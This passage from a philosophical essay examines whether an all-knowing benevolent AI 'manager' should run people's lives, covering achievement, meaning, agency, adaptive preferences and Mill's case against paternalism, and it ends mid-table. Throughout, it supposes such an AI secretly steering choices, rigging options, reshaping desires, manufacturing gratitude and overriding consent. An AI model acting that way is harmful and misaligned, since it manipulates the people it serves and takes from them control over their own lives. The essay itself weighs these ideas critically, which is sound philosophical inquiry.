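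A manager that aims only at happiness would find that hard. It would let Ines fail on one ridge if the defeat made a later success sweeter, as it did for Ruth's pupil, but it would have no reason to let her fail if she would just be miserable and give up climbing. With complete information, it would know beforehand which attempts would end that way. So anyone who defends the dome by promising real failures has to give up the welfare premise and let people be less happy so that they can achieve something.

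The manager might try to avoid the failures by giving Ines the skill overnight. Karlan imagines a violinist who comes into existence three seconds before a concert with all of a virtuoso's abilities, then plays a very difficult Paganini concerto without a mistake. He thinks this would be a real achievement. On Bradford's account, it isn't an achievement if the playing took no effort. Danaher and Nyholm would count a professional's years of training towards her achievement even if the performance is easy, but this violinist has never practised. The case suggests that skill can matter without effort, though she doesn't seem to deserve as much credit for the concerto as someone who spent years learning it.

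### Games in a world without work

Bernard Suits defended a life of unnecessary challenges in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue that sides with Aesop's grasshopper, who played all summer, against the ant, who worked. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka explains that this definition has three parts. The player has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing, since he would use the machine if he could.

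Mountaineering is a game by this definition, because climbers could often take a helicopter. The manager could put Ines on the summit in a second, but that option diminishes her climb no more than the option of a helicopter does.

In Suits's utopia, people have everything they need without working for it, so they mainly play games. They can get a house by telepathy, but Hurka (2019) describes them building houses with carpentry and bricklaying because it takes skill. Suits thinks that work is meant to make itself unnecessary. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he says that prudent people sacrifice something good, such as leisure, only when they must do so for something better, such as survival, and that ideally they would never have to. If prudence succeeded completely, there would be no work left. A defender of the dome needs Suits to be recommending this world, but Philosophical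 Disquisitions (2018) asks whether he is only predicting it, since better technology may take us there anyway.

Suits considers playing games the highest good. *The Grasshopper's Error* (2015) goes at least as far, arguing that the best life is one that a person plays as a game. Hurka thinks games are only one good among many, but he finds two kinds of value in them. Players do something difficult, and if they play for the game's own sake, they also love the difficulty that makes it good. In his reply to Hurka in *Games and the Good*, Tasioulas holds that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both.

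This disagreement affects how bad the secret rope is. Suits defines playing as an attempt, so Ines was playing all day, whatever the manager did at the crack. She got most of the climb's value if play is the main good in climbing, but missed much of it if achievement is.

### Problems that needed solving

Hurka points out that games can't replace everything that work offers. People in utopia could go through the procedures of farming or medicine, but nobody would eat or recover because of their work, since pressing a button would produce the food or the cure. He thinks that achieving a goal is worth more when the goal is good in itself. If someone spends his life working to preserve Venice, his life's work is better if the city survives because of him than if it is destroyed. For the same reason, Hurka thinks we should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. Some goods can't exist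 in a perfect world, and Hurka recalls G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain.

Karlan gives a scientific example. Predicting how a protein folds used to take great skill and ingenuity, but the AI system AlphaFold can now do it accurately. He thinks people could still practise the skill as a game, but universities would probably stop paying them to do it.

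Danaher and Nyholm add that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. A nurse who carries water upstairs by the teaspoon deserves no more credit than one who uses a jug. The nurse is trying to get water to a patient, and the spoon only delays it. Climbing is different because Ines wants to climb, so taking the helicopter would defeat her purpose. Bradford accepts that washing clothes on a washboard, which is also needlessly hard, would be an achievement, but thinks we usually have better ones to pursue. She also points out that many people bake their own bread when they could easily get better bread, which suggests that they find the difficulty worthwhile.

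The manager could leave some real problems for people to solve. But if it leaves a disease for a researcher to cure, other people will stay ill just so that she can be useful. A benevolent manager could hardly justify that, though it might leave minor problems such as leaking roofs. Other tasks would still need people even if the manager solved every problem it could. If Ruth has wronged a friend, for example, nobody else can apologize for her. Bradford counts good relationships and raising a family as achievements, and the manager can't take these over without changing what they are. So doctors and farmers would lose much more under the dome than climbers or friends would. Hurka thinks that a utopia could still be better on the whole than any world where people need such work done.

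### Is it only the satisfaction?

A hedonist can explain all this the way Silverstein explains our attachment to reality. Finishing something difficult usually brings satisfaction, so we come to want achievement for its own sake. We then dislike the idea of the secret rope, even though Ines's day on the mountain was just as happy with it.

This explanation is strongest on difficulty. Bradford remarks that it is strange for something good to involve difficulty, which we usually try to avoid. Her own explanation draws on perfectionism, the view that it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. Competence exercises reason, and she argues that difficulty exercises the will. Von Kriegstein doubts that the value of exercising the will is as uncontroversial as she suggests.

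Karlan borrows an example from the philosopher Hirji that casts doubt on the view that difficulty is good in itself. A brother and sister in Elizabethan England are both gifted poets. He has every opportunity and becomes famous, while she has to fit her writing around the housework and produces weaker poems with much more effort. The view implies that her struggle partly makes up for the poems she couldn't write, which seems wrong when her society kept her from developing her talent. A hedonist can say instead that a struggle is good for people when it leads to enjoyment, and that hers mostly didn't.

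The explanation works less well for causal credit. Ines makes the same effort and feels the same satisfaction with or without the rope, but most climbers would rather have climbed the crack themselves. If she found out about the rope years later, she would be upset, and a hedonist can count that distress as a harm. But the reason for it would be that she had never climbed the crack, not that she had been less happy that day than she remembered. Her distress makes sense only if she already cared about having climbed it herself. As with Ruth and her grandmother's biscuits, how Ines came to care about this doesn't settle whether it is worth caring about.

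Karlan notes that Bradford and her critics ask what makes achievements valuable, whether or not they benefit the achiever. The hedonist can therefore also reply that the climb without the rope was more valuable but that both days were equally good for Ines. To refute the welfare premise, a critic has to show that the achievement was good for her. It probably was, since a friend who wished her well would want her to have climbed the crack herself. But that wish is as hard to separate from admiration as a parent's wish for her daughter to have Ruth's life rather than Clara's.

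## Meaning when nothing depends on us

Someone who doesn't care much about achievement may still want her life to mean something. Ruth thinks hers does, partly because her pupils need a teacher. But her manager could teach them better, and if she found that out, she might wonder what she was for.

The manager could take Ruth's worry away without giving her anything to do. Astral Codex Ten points out that people often call an MDMA trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives. A manager that understood the brain completely could make Ruth feel the same way about folding towels. But the feeling would make folding towels a meaningful way to spend her life only if a life is meaningful whenever it feels meaningful.

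### The contented Sisyphus

Richard Taylor (1970), in *The Meaning of Life*, defended something close to that view. He starts with Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a stone up a hill forever, starting again each time it rolled back down. Taylor argues that this existence is meaningless because nothing comes of it, which would still be true if the stone were a pebble. If Sisyphus instead pushed up many stones that stayed at the top, and built a beautiful, lasting temple out of them, his work would have a point.

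Taylor then keeps the task the same but changes what Sisyphus wants. The gods put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones, and they promise that he can do so for eternity. His punishment now satisfies the desire they gave him. The stone and the hill are real, so Nozick's complaint about losing contact with reality has little force here. Sisyphus's life resembles the managed-life version of the dome.

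Taylor says at first that the new desire adds no meaning, but he reconsiders when he imagines the temple finished. Sisyphus would have nothing left to do except look at it and would be bored forever. Taylor concludes that what counts is having something to do and the will to do it, so the meaning of life comes from within us. He says migrating birds would gain nothing from a cage with plenty of food, because flying is what matters to them. If he is right, the manager can make any life meaningful by making the person keen on whatever she is doing.

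The comparison isn't fair, though, because one Sisyphus is busy and the other is idle. Suppose both are busy and equally keen. One rolls the same stone forever, while the other builds a temple, then a bridge, then a school, and people use them all. If only a person's own will mattered, the builder's life would be no more meaningful than the stone-roller's, which is hard to believe. A school that stands for eighty years teaches children for eighty years, even if, as Taylor would point out, every building crumbles in the end.

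Taylor later gave up the view. In *Do desejo à criatividade*, Moncavo (2020) traces the change to two articles from the 1980s, in which Taylor holds that a person's own contentment does not matter if she spends her life on worthless activities, and that a meaningful life has to be creative.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) argues that meaning depends on both a person's feelings and the worth of what she does. In her view, it arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on it. A bored worker on a useful assembly line doesn't feel the attraction, while the contented Sisyphus and a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand are attracted to something that isn't worthwhile.

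A worthwhile effect isn't enough to make a person's life more meaningful if the person doesn't care about it. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone-rolling happens to scare off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. Wolf can't see how this makes Sisyphus's life more meaningful if he doesn't care about it. So the manager couldn't make Ruth's life meaningful by secretly finding a use for her folded towels.

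Wolf can think of only two ways the substance could make stone-rolling fulfilling. Either it makes Sisyphus see something in the stones that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so that he can't tell how pointless the task is. Both leave him worse off in at least one respect. She allows that he may still be better off overall, given that he has to roll stones anyway, but adds that it would be better still not to be Sisyphus. Under the capacity premise, the dome's manager can change people's circumstances, so it would have no need to give Ruth a feeling of meaning in place of something worth doing, unless the feeling was all that counted.

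Moncavo replies on Taylor's behalf that none of us chose our desire to live, and we don't all think of ourselves as its victims. That would answer someone who objected only to where Sisyphus got his desire, but Wolf also objects that rolling stones isn't worth doing. A mother doesn't choose to love her child either, but her love differs from Sisyphus's desire because the child is worth loving.

Wolf thinks we care about meaning because we can look at our lives from outside and want them to seem worthwhile from there. She connects this with our wish not to be alone, which we can't satisfy just by feeling that we have company. A hedonist will answer that loneliness is bad only because of how it feels, which takes us back to the dispute about Ruth and Clara. Wolf also admits that she has no theory of what makes an object worthy that satisfies her, which is a further difficulty for her account.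 Her working assumption is that almost anything many people have valued over a long time really is valuable. Ruth's music and her friendship with the beekeeper easily meet that generous standard.

### Being unnecessary

Wolf's account therefore doesn't condemn the managed life by itself. Ruth loves things that are worth loving and spends her days on them. Someone who still thinks that the dome would rob her of meaning has to add that something must depend on her:

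1. A person's life is meaningful only if her actions make a difference to something of worth.
2. Under complete management, everything of worth would go just as well without her actions.

Conclusion: under complete management, nobody's life is meaningful.

The first premise is most plausible for work such as medicine and research. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Harvey Lederman (2025) writes that he grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. He now has fits of dread about a future in which machines make all the discoveries. Despite his upbringing, he argues that being first isn't what matters. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life was any worse, because Fleming was the one who relieved human suffering.

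That seems right about being first, but in Lederman's story the alien never sent us any penicillin. If it had supplied every hospital on Earth by 1900, Fleming's discovery would have saved nobody, and he might reasonably have felt his work had become pointless. The manager of the dome, unlike the alien, would supply the hospitals. So the example gives us no reason to stop caring whether we make a difference, and if anything it suggests that we should care.

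The first premise is too strong if it covers every meaningful life, because many activities don't get their meaning from results. Wolf mentions visiting a friend in a coma, which may do him no good. She also writes philosophy, and bakes elaborate cakes because she loves good food and wants to share it. She counts honouring something valuable as a way of engaging with it, along with creating or protecting it, and a person can honour Bach without improving his music. Lederman similarly thinks some understanding is good in itself, even if someone or something else reached it first.

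The argument also assumes that an action makes no difference if things would have gone as well without it. Suppose two lifeguards see a child in trouble, and one swims out while the other stands ready. The child would have lived either way, but the woman who swam out did save him, and she can remember it as one of the best things she ever did. Most doctors' work is similar, since they have colleagues who could have treated the same patients. Still, a lifeguard with a tireless and faultless substitute on every shift might begin to wonder why she came to work, and Ruth would be in much the same position if she knew about her manager.

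### What a substitute can't do

The second premise is most convincing if only happiness has value, because the manager can produce happiness without anyone's help. But anyone who thinks people need meaning as well as happiness already values other things, and the manager can't supply all of them. It can send Ruth a letter that cheers her up, but it can't send her one from her brother, because only he can write that. Before she met the beekeeper, the manager could have arranged for her to have a different friend instead. Now that they are friends, a more amusing stranger wouldn't do if she wanted to see the beekeeper.

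Bostrom looks for purposes of this kind in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem and nobody's effort is needed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, presents the book as a series of answers to people with ever stricter ideas about what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to artificial bliss could spend her time on art or on the truths science has already discovered. If she ran out of profound insights, she could still enjoy a cup of tea, which may be as good the 162,330th time as the first. Someone who also wants drama and the chance of failure could play sports or climb Everest, much as in Suits's utopia of games.

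Meaning is harder to find when a person insists on making a positive difference. Bostrom suggests, among other things, that somebody could pledge to be sad unless she climbs Everest. Alexander rightly finds this gimmicky, but friends create needs like this without any pledge. If Ruth promises to come to the beekeeper's birthday supper and doesn't turn up, he will be disappointed, and no other guest can make up for her absence.

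Bostrom suggests religious ritual and honouring the dead for people who want a purpose that nobody has invented for their benefit. A robot can't fast on someone's behalf, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. Alexander thinks Bostrom's book offers little to someone who wants to make a unique contribution to the lives of many living people, though he adds that most people don't make such a contribution now.

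Alexander doubts that even the surviving purposes are safe. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much every weightlifter would lift after a year, and the contest would hardly be worth holding. If superintelligent people could prove that a religion was true, going to church might become a chore like filing taxes. He also complains that the book contains no story set in its utopia, and he isn't sure he could write one in which the characters' lives seem happy and meaningful from the outside.

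The weightlifting example is mainly about suspense, which depends on what people know. Football fans enjoy a recorded match if nobody tells them the score, and Ruth's manager could withhold its forecasts. Proof of a god's existence wouldn't have to spoil worship either, because people can thank someone whose existence they don't doubt. It would be worse for worshippers if the manager knew there was no god. They would still sing with their neighbours, but the love at the centre of their lives would have no object, and on Wolf's account much of the meaning they felt would be an illusion.

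Alexander's favourite idea in the book is the "utopia-free zone", a place where no machine will come to the rescue, which Bostrom mentions only briefly. Two climbers roped together there would really need each other. But if one fell into a crevasse and begged for the rescue she had given up, a benevolent manager would find it hard to leave her there.

Bostrom thinks loving parents might give up raising their children, even though parenthood looks like the clearest case of being needed. As Lederman reports the argument, a robot could be unfailingly patient with a child, so a parent who sometimes snaps would be selfish to interfere. Lederman isn't sure. Much of what parents do meets small needs, and he thinks the value people get from helping one another might outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

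The child may also want a particular person. Suppose Ines has a five-year-old son who calls for her when he wakes from a nightmare. A robot might calm him sooner, but he wants his mother, and she doesn't have to be the best at comforting children for him to need her. If the manager had given him to the robot at birth, he would be calling for the robot instead. A manager that cared only about happiness might prefer that, since mothers get tired, fall ill and eventually die. So the second premise is false of the dome if the manager lets people become attached to one another, but it could be nearly true if the manager prevented such attachments.

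### Could happiness make up for the loss?

Lederman distinguishes grieving for something from thinking the world is worse without it. He describes the Italian valley where his in-laws live, whose dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. The young people no longer speak these dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people mourn what is disappearing, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal. He expects to grieve in the same way for needed work. He thinks helping others through one's work is good in itself, so a world without it would lose something of value. But he thinks love, art and freely chosen projects would more than make up for the loss.

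Wolf is less sure that such comparisons have answers. She says there may be no answer to whether a woman who adopts a severely disabled child has a better life for herself than she would have had with more comfort and less worry. The mother may not care, because she is glad for the child's sake that she adopted. But even if we can't say exactly how much happiness a given amount of meaning is worth, some cases are clear, and Ruth would be foolish to accept forty years of agony for a slightly more meaningful job.

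The comparison is easier still for many people whose lives are miserable. Wolf notes that poverty, illness and politics leave many people without the freedom or leisure to pursue anything they would love. They have little meaning to lose, and the manager could make their lives both happier and more meaningful by giving them food, health and time. Lederman also reminds those who fear the end of work how bad most work is. He mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who gave up looking for a job because he couldn't find one that left him time for himself. Luo cycled to Tibet and back and started reading philosophy.

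Some people have miserable lives because others need them so badly. Consider a woman who walks four hours a day to fetch water for her children, who would go thirsty without her. If being needed were what mattered most, laying a pipe to her village would seriously wrong her, but nobody would refuse to lay it for that reason. She carries the water for her children's sake and would be delighted if it came out of a tap. Lederman makes a similar point when he calls it narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

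Relieving misery doesn't require managing someone's whole life, though. Once the woman has her tap and her children are well, the manager could leave her to decide what to do with the four hours. If it went on to arrange her friendships and her work, it might make her happier still, but her life would be less meaningful. Wolf's doubt then becomes serious. If neither life is better for her, the manager would be no more justified in imposing the happier one than it was in choosing between the convent and the crowded house for Ruth.

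## Agency and desires shaped by the manager

The woman with the new tap now has four free hours a day. She has options if there are several things she could do with the time. She makes a choice if she picks one of them herself, and her choice determines the outcome if she does that thing because she picked it. A person can have some of these without the others. In a lift with a dead "close door" button, a passenger can choose to press it, but the doors close when they would have closed anyway. Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002), in *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*, similarly separated choice from control. Either the participant or the experimenter picked an envelope that set how long the participant expected to work on a task, and the envelopes held either different times or the same one. A participant who picked between identical envelopes made a choice, but it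 had no effect on the time she was given.

Agency means acting on one's own choices and having them affect what happens. It might be good for people because it makes them happier, or good in itself. Someone could believe either without believing that anyone has a right to agency. If agency is only a means to happiness, the manager already has a reason to give people some.

### Choice in a nursing home

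The best-known evidence that choice makes people happier comes from a nursing home in Connecticut. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that many residents of such homes were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could make choices about things like their furniture, and each had a plant to look after. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the nurses watered the plants.

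Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility had improved in alertness, activity and general well-being compared with the others. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, gives figures for 45 residents, about half of those in the experiment. Average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 among those with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 among the others, a statistically significant difference.

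The 1977 follow-up made the experiment famous. Eighteen months after the first study, nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents as better off, and fewer of them had died (7 of 47, compared with 13 of 44 on the second floor). Rodin and Langer gave the difference in deaths a z-score of 3.14, which would make it very unlikely to be chance, but they had miscalculated and later published a correction that reduced the score to about 1.73. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014) puts the corrected probability at about 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about eight times in a hundred. *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, published by McKnight's, reports a count in which other scholars had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times.

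Another problem is that the researchers assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the two treatments. Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants* that one floor might have had more sun or kinder nurses. He also concludes that responsibility had no true effect on mortality, but a study of 91 people could easily miss a real effect. The experiment is some evidence that responsibility makes people happier, and much weaker evidence that it keeps them alive.

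Richard Schulz ran a similar study, also published in 1976, in which students visited the residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the students came and how long they stayed. Others only knew the times in advance, others got visits at random, and a fourth group got none. The residents who controlled the visits and those who only knew the times did about equally well, and both groups did better than those with random visits or none. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents over the next few years, the benefits had gone. The two groups that had gained most had declined sharply after the study ended, most likely because the students had stopped coming, while the other two had stayed about the same.

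A manager that wanted people to be happy would therefore leave them some choices and be wary of taking them back. It is less clear whether the choices would have to be real. In Schulz's study, predictability did as much good as control. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* reports that people with a stronger sense of control were less likely to die over twelve years, even after the researchers allowed for age and other differences. This does not prove that the feeling protects anyone, because a worsening illness could both weaken someone's sense of control and shorten their life. But the researchers measured how much control people felt they had, and if that feeling is what helps, fake choices would work as well as real ones until people found out.

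The manager would keep its real beliefs hidden, whereas nursing-home staff would probably reveal theirs. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes a later version of the experiment, with bird feeders, in which an administrator told one group of residents "your happiness is our responsibility". Ruth's manager believes this about her, but it would tell her that her happiness is her own responsibility, because that would make her happier.

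### Foresight and the extra $250

If something is wrong with a convincing dead button, agency must be worth having for more than the feeling. It helps to start with a case where the manager knows everything and does nothing. Suppose that it knew a year ago that Ruth would paint her kitchen yellow. She compared the samples, liked the yellow and bought it. Had she been going to choose green, the manager would have foreseen green instead. A friend who knows that she always orders the fish hasn't ordered it for her, and the manager's forecast takes nothing from her either. (It may have to keep the forecast to itself, though. If Ruth were contrary enough to do the opposite of whatever it announced, no announcement about her kitchen could come true.)

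A manager can undermine people's agency by acting on what it foresees. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, imagines an AI that predicts you will earn $999,750 and wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It hands you $250 and leaves. You seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself, but the AI would have made up any shortfall, so you would have had a million dollars however little you worked.

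He compares this with an AI that gives you a flat $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn what you can. You then have $1,000,000 + *e*, or $1,999,750, and every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. This AI gives you four thousand times as much money as the other one and leaves more of the outcome to you.

After the AI has handed over the $250 and gone, you would still be poor if you stopped working. But the AI based the amount on a forecast of your work, so if you had been going to stop, it would have given you more.

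Yudkowsky himself raises a harder objection. Suppose the AI gives you the flat million because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. Then it is steering you again, although you get the same cheque. Yudkowsky accepts that we can care about the AI's reasoning, odd as that seems when its behaviour is identical, because we sometimes care how we got somewhere as well as where we got to. One of his readers answered more simply that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. That seems right. We can judge how much Ruth's life is up to her by how much the outcome would change if she acted differently, without knowing the manager's motives.

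### A manager that waits and one that sets the menu

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in 1969 in which a man called Black wants Jones to make a certain decision. Black will interfere with Jones's mind only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones makes the decision Black wants for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he couldn't have done anything else. Critics have asked how Black could know what Jones was about to decide unless something had already fixed the decision. The dome case answers this only by stipulating that the manager has complete information.

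Suppose Ruth considers selling her grandmother's piano to pay for a long trip, but decides to keep it. If she had been about to sell it, the manager would have changed her mind. She still weighed the trip against the piano and decided for her own reasons. But she had no control over whether the piano stayed, because the manager would have made sure she kept it whatever she was inclined to do.

For one decision, that is a small loss at most. The lifeguard who swam out did save the child, even though her colleague would have done it if she hadn't. Likewise, Ruth did keep the piano. Someone might still object to the manager having power over Ruth, whether or not it uses that power, but that objection isn't about how her life went.

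However, a manager that works for the greatest happiness would soon intervene, because people often decide against their own happiness, as Ruth would have done by applying to the conservatory. Whenever the manager changed her mind, she would lack control over the decision and would not have made it herself. She couldn't tell by introspection which decisions were her own, so if she knew about the arrangement, she would have reason to doubt even the ones she really made.

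The manager can steer a person's choices without directly altering her mind, by arranging her options. For example, Ruth finds three holiday brochures in her letterbox and picks the lake. She would have gone to the coast if she had picked it. But the manager sent those three brochures because it knew that she would pick the lake from among them and be happiest there. Similarly, when a magician forces a card, the spectator really does take a card from the pack, but the magician has determined which one it will be.

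Ruth's tastes help to determine where she goes, just as a plant helps to determine how a gardener waters it. If she hated water, the manager would have sent other brochures. But her own planning makes hardly any difference, because the manager has already allowed for it. She also never gets the chance to choose badly and learn from it.

Parents, shops and geography also limit everyone's options, as a defender can point out, but not so exactly that only one result is possible. Yudkowsky says that human helpers can't predict a person well enough to control everything that happens to her, so what she gets still depends partly on what she does. Even so, he notes that some parents help so much that their children never become strong. A child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund can still do things, but has little need to.

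This explains why the manager's holding the tram might matter when a jammed door wouldn't. If Ruth had decided to walk that morning, the door would have jammed anyway, and she would have missed the beekeeper. The manager would have sent him down her street. Over one tram ride, this difference in what would have happened hardly makes Ruth's actual life worse, and some people will doubt that it ever could. But if the manager compensates for her choices in this way for forty years, her plans have almost no influence on how her life turns out, despite the effort she puts into them. A hedonist won't count that as a loss to her. Anyone who thinks Ruth's life was better than Clara's has a reason to count it as one, since Clara was also mistaken about what her efforts did.

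### The contented slave

The manager wouldn't need to choose the brochures carefully if it could make Ruth love any holiday it gave her. The philosopher Jon Elster studied a milder process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they change to fit what a person can get, without her intending it or usually noticing. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as when someone who can't afford a grand piano teaches herself to enjoy her small upright. Elster asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to fit what it offers.

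Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, quotes George Fitzhugh and James Henry Hammond, who defended slavery in the American South in the 1850s by claiming that the slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had already explained in 1845 that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy, and applies this to a future in which a well-meaning AI becomes the legal guardian of all humans and makes better decisions for them than they could make themselves.

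Douglass's answer to Fitzhugh and Hammond was right because their claim that slaves were happy was false. It doesn't work against the manager, which can actually make people happy. Krook's stronger claim would settle the matter, but only by building freedom into the meaning of "happy". A hedonist could accept that definition and argue about pleasure instead. So we have to imagine a slave who is content because his master has completely shaped his desires, and ask what follows from his contentment.

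A person's satisfaction is normally good evidence that her life suits her, because people whose lives don't suit them tend to be dissatisfied. Suppose half the lives Ruth might lead would suit her, and she would be satisfied with 80% of those and 20% of the rest. If nobody has shaped her desires and she is satisfied, there is an 80% chance that her life suits her. Now suppose the manager makes sure she will be satisfied with any life it gives her. She would then be satisfied either way, so the chance that her life suits her is still 50%. We might still trust the manager to have picked a suitable life, but our evidence would be the manager's record, not Ruth's feelings.

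A hedonist needs no such evidence, since she counts any happy life as suiting Ruth, but then she can't object to slavery on behalf of the contented slave. She can condemn it only for its effects on other people, or because no master can produce such contentment.

The manager can't justify the shaping by pointing to Ruth's later approval either. Suppose it turns her from someone who loves a noisy house into someone who loves silence, then tells her everything, and she thanks it. Her thanks can't show that silence was the better choice, because she would also have thanked it for making her love noise even more. A manager that can produce gratitude could justify almost anything this way. The case would be different if Ruth had asked for the change beforehand. When a woman of thirty thanks her mother for making her practise the piano, her thanks are better evidence, because plenty of people whose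 mothers did the same are still angry about it.

### Is upbringing any different?

That mother also shaped her daughter's desires, as Ruth's grandmother did with biscuits. Nobody chooses her first values. A defender of the dome can argue that if the manager's influence makes Ruth's desires suspect, then upbringing makes everyone's desires suspect, and Ruth is no worse off than anybody else.

At 46, Ruth already has aims and a way of judging what is worth doing, and the manager bypasses them. A small child, by contrast, has to learn from someone to care about things. This difference is a good reason to leave Ruth's desires alone, but it doesn't apply to children born in the dome, whom the manager could shape from the beginning.

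Parents also have less control than the manager over what their children come to want. A child whose parents want her to be a doctor may decide to be a drummer. Teachers, friends and books influence her too, and she has to work out what she wants from all of these influences. But it would be strange if upbringing were acceptable only because it usually fails, since parents who reliably raised curious and independent children wouldn't be doing anything sinister.

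Whether people can find fault with how they were shaped seems to matter more than the fact that someone shaped them. We trust most thermometers even though somebody made them, but not one whose maker glued the needle at 20 degrees. Parents can teach a child to love music and also to ask whether music is worth a life's work, and she may one day decide that it isn't. If she instead looks back and approves of her upbringing, her approval is some evidence in its favour. A manager could raise children in the same way, but it would have to let their judgement develop without tuning it to produce a particular verdict, and accept that some of them would reject the life it had planned for them.

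There is no sharp line between developing a child's judgement and fixing it in advance. Parents fix some of their children's views themselves, for instance when they bring up a child never to question the family religion, and a manager that knew how each child's judgement would develop would find it hard not to choose the development it preferred. Still, the comparison with upbringing only supports a manager that cares about more than happiness. If doubts about being managed would make people less happy, a manager that cared only about happiness would raise children who never had any.

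### Better rules and no meddling gods

Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts on fun theory, his name for the study of what would make life good in a world that technology had perfected. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* counts love, learning and challenge among the things people need besides pleasure. In "Amputation of Destiny", Yudkowsky complains that the superintelligent Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels leave the human characters too little to do that matters.

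His suggestion in *Free to Optimize* starts from the legal practice of following precedent. He used to think that judges did this out of respect for the past, which seemed foolish when later judges know more. He then learned that its purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can make their own plans. A superintelligence could similarly help people by giving them a world with better rules that are stable enough to understand and use. Gravity, for example, has no exceptions, so engineers have learned to work with it when they design aeroplanes, and nobody prays for it to be suspended. In a world with better rules, wounds might never become infected and crops might never fail, but the superintelligence would not hold trams for individual passengers.

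One reader worried that the rules we would want might be so complicated that only a mind could apply them, which would leave us living under an alien intelligence after all. The answer in another comment is that the rules can be complicated as long as people can predict them. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of physics, but most people find it easier to predict.

A further difficulty is that a manager with complete information can foresee how Ruth's life would go under every possible set of rules. If it picks the set that leads her to the life it wants for her, it is steering her as it would with the brochures, only on a larger scale. To leave the outcome to her, it has to choose rules for general reasons, such as preventing disease, and ignore what it knows about where they will lead her. Judges do something similar when they follow a precedent even though they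 can see that it will go badly for the person in front of them.

So the manager would leave the conservatory's advertisement where Ruth could see it. The manager could offer forecasts to anyone who wanted them, as a weather service does, and tell her about the second winter if she asked. If she went without asking, or asked and went anyway, it would have to let her be lonely.

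## Paternalism and consent when the manager knows best

A manager that lets Ruth go to the conservatory and be lonely there allows a mistake it could prevent. The permission premise would let it step in without her agreement, because it knows what is best for her. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known case against that idea, gives two defenses of people's freedom to run their own lives.

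### Mill's two defences

One of Mill's defences is that Ruth cares more about her own well-being than anyone else does and knows far more about her feelings and circumstances, so when the public interferes in matters that concern only her, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. His other defence is that individuality is part of a good life. He says that people who let the world choose their plan of life need only an ape's ability to imitate, while people who choose for themselves have to observe, foresee, judge and stick to their decisions. Mill admits that others might guide a person along a good path without his doing any of this, but he asks what such a person would be worth as a human being.

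If a neighbour had hidden the conservatory's advertisement, Ruth could object that neighbours are poor judges of such things. She can't say that about a manager with complete information. A formula illustrates the difference, though nobody could actually measure the quantities in it. Someone may intervene in another person's life if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *K*

where *p* is the chance that the intervention is right, *B* is the gain to her if it is, *L* is her loss if it isn't, and *K* is the cost of overriding someone as such. Suppose that *B* and *L* are both 10 and *K* is 3. A neighbour who is right 60% of the time can expect to do Ruth 6 − 4 = 2 units of good. That is less than 3, so he should leave the advertisement alone, and he would have to be right more than 65% of the time before he could touch it. The manager is always right, so it can expect to do 10 units of good, and it may intervene.

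Mill's defence of individuality is harder to place in the formula. If choosing for herself is good for Ruth, losing a choice makes her life worse, and a benevolent manager would already have subtracted that loss from *B*. If staying at home is worth 14 units to her in happiness, and she loses the equivalent of 4 because she never chose to stay, she still gains 10 and the manager still hides the advertisement. Mill might well have accepted this way of counting, since he wrote that he would not rely on abstract right and that utility was the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions. Individuality then gives the manager a good reason to interfere much less often, but it doesn't let Ruth veto interference that leaves her better off overall.

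She has a veto only if overriding her is wrong for a strong enough reason besides its effect on how well her life goes. The table shows how much depends on this, with the loss from a wrong intervention fixed at 10.

| Cost of overriding someone (*K*) | Neighbour, right 60% of the time, gain of 10 | Manager, always right, gain of 10 | Manager, always right, gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | May intervene | May intervene | May intervene |
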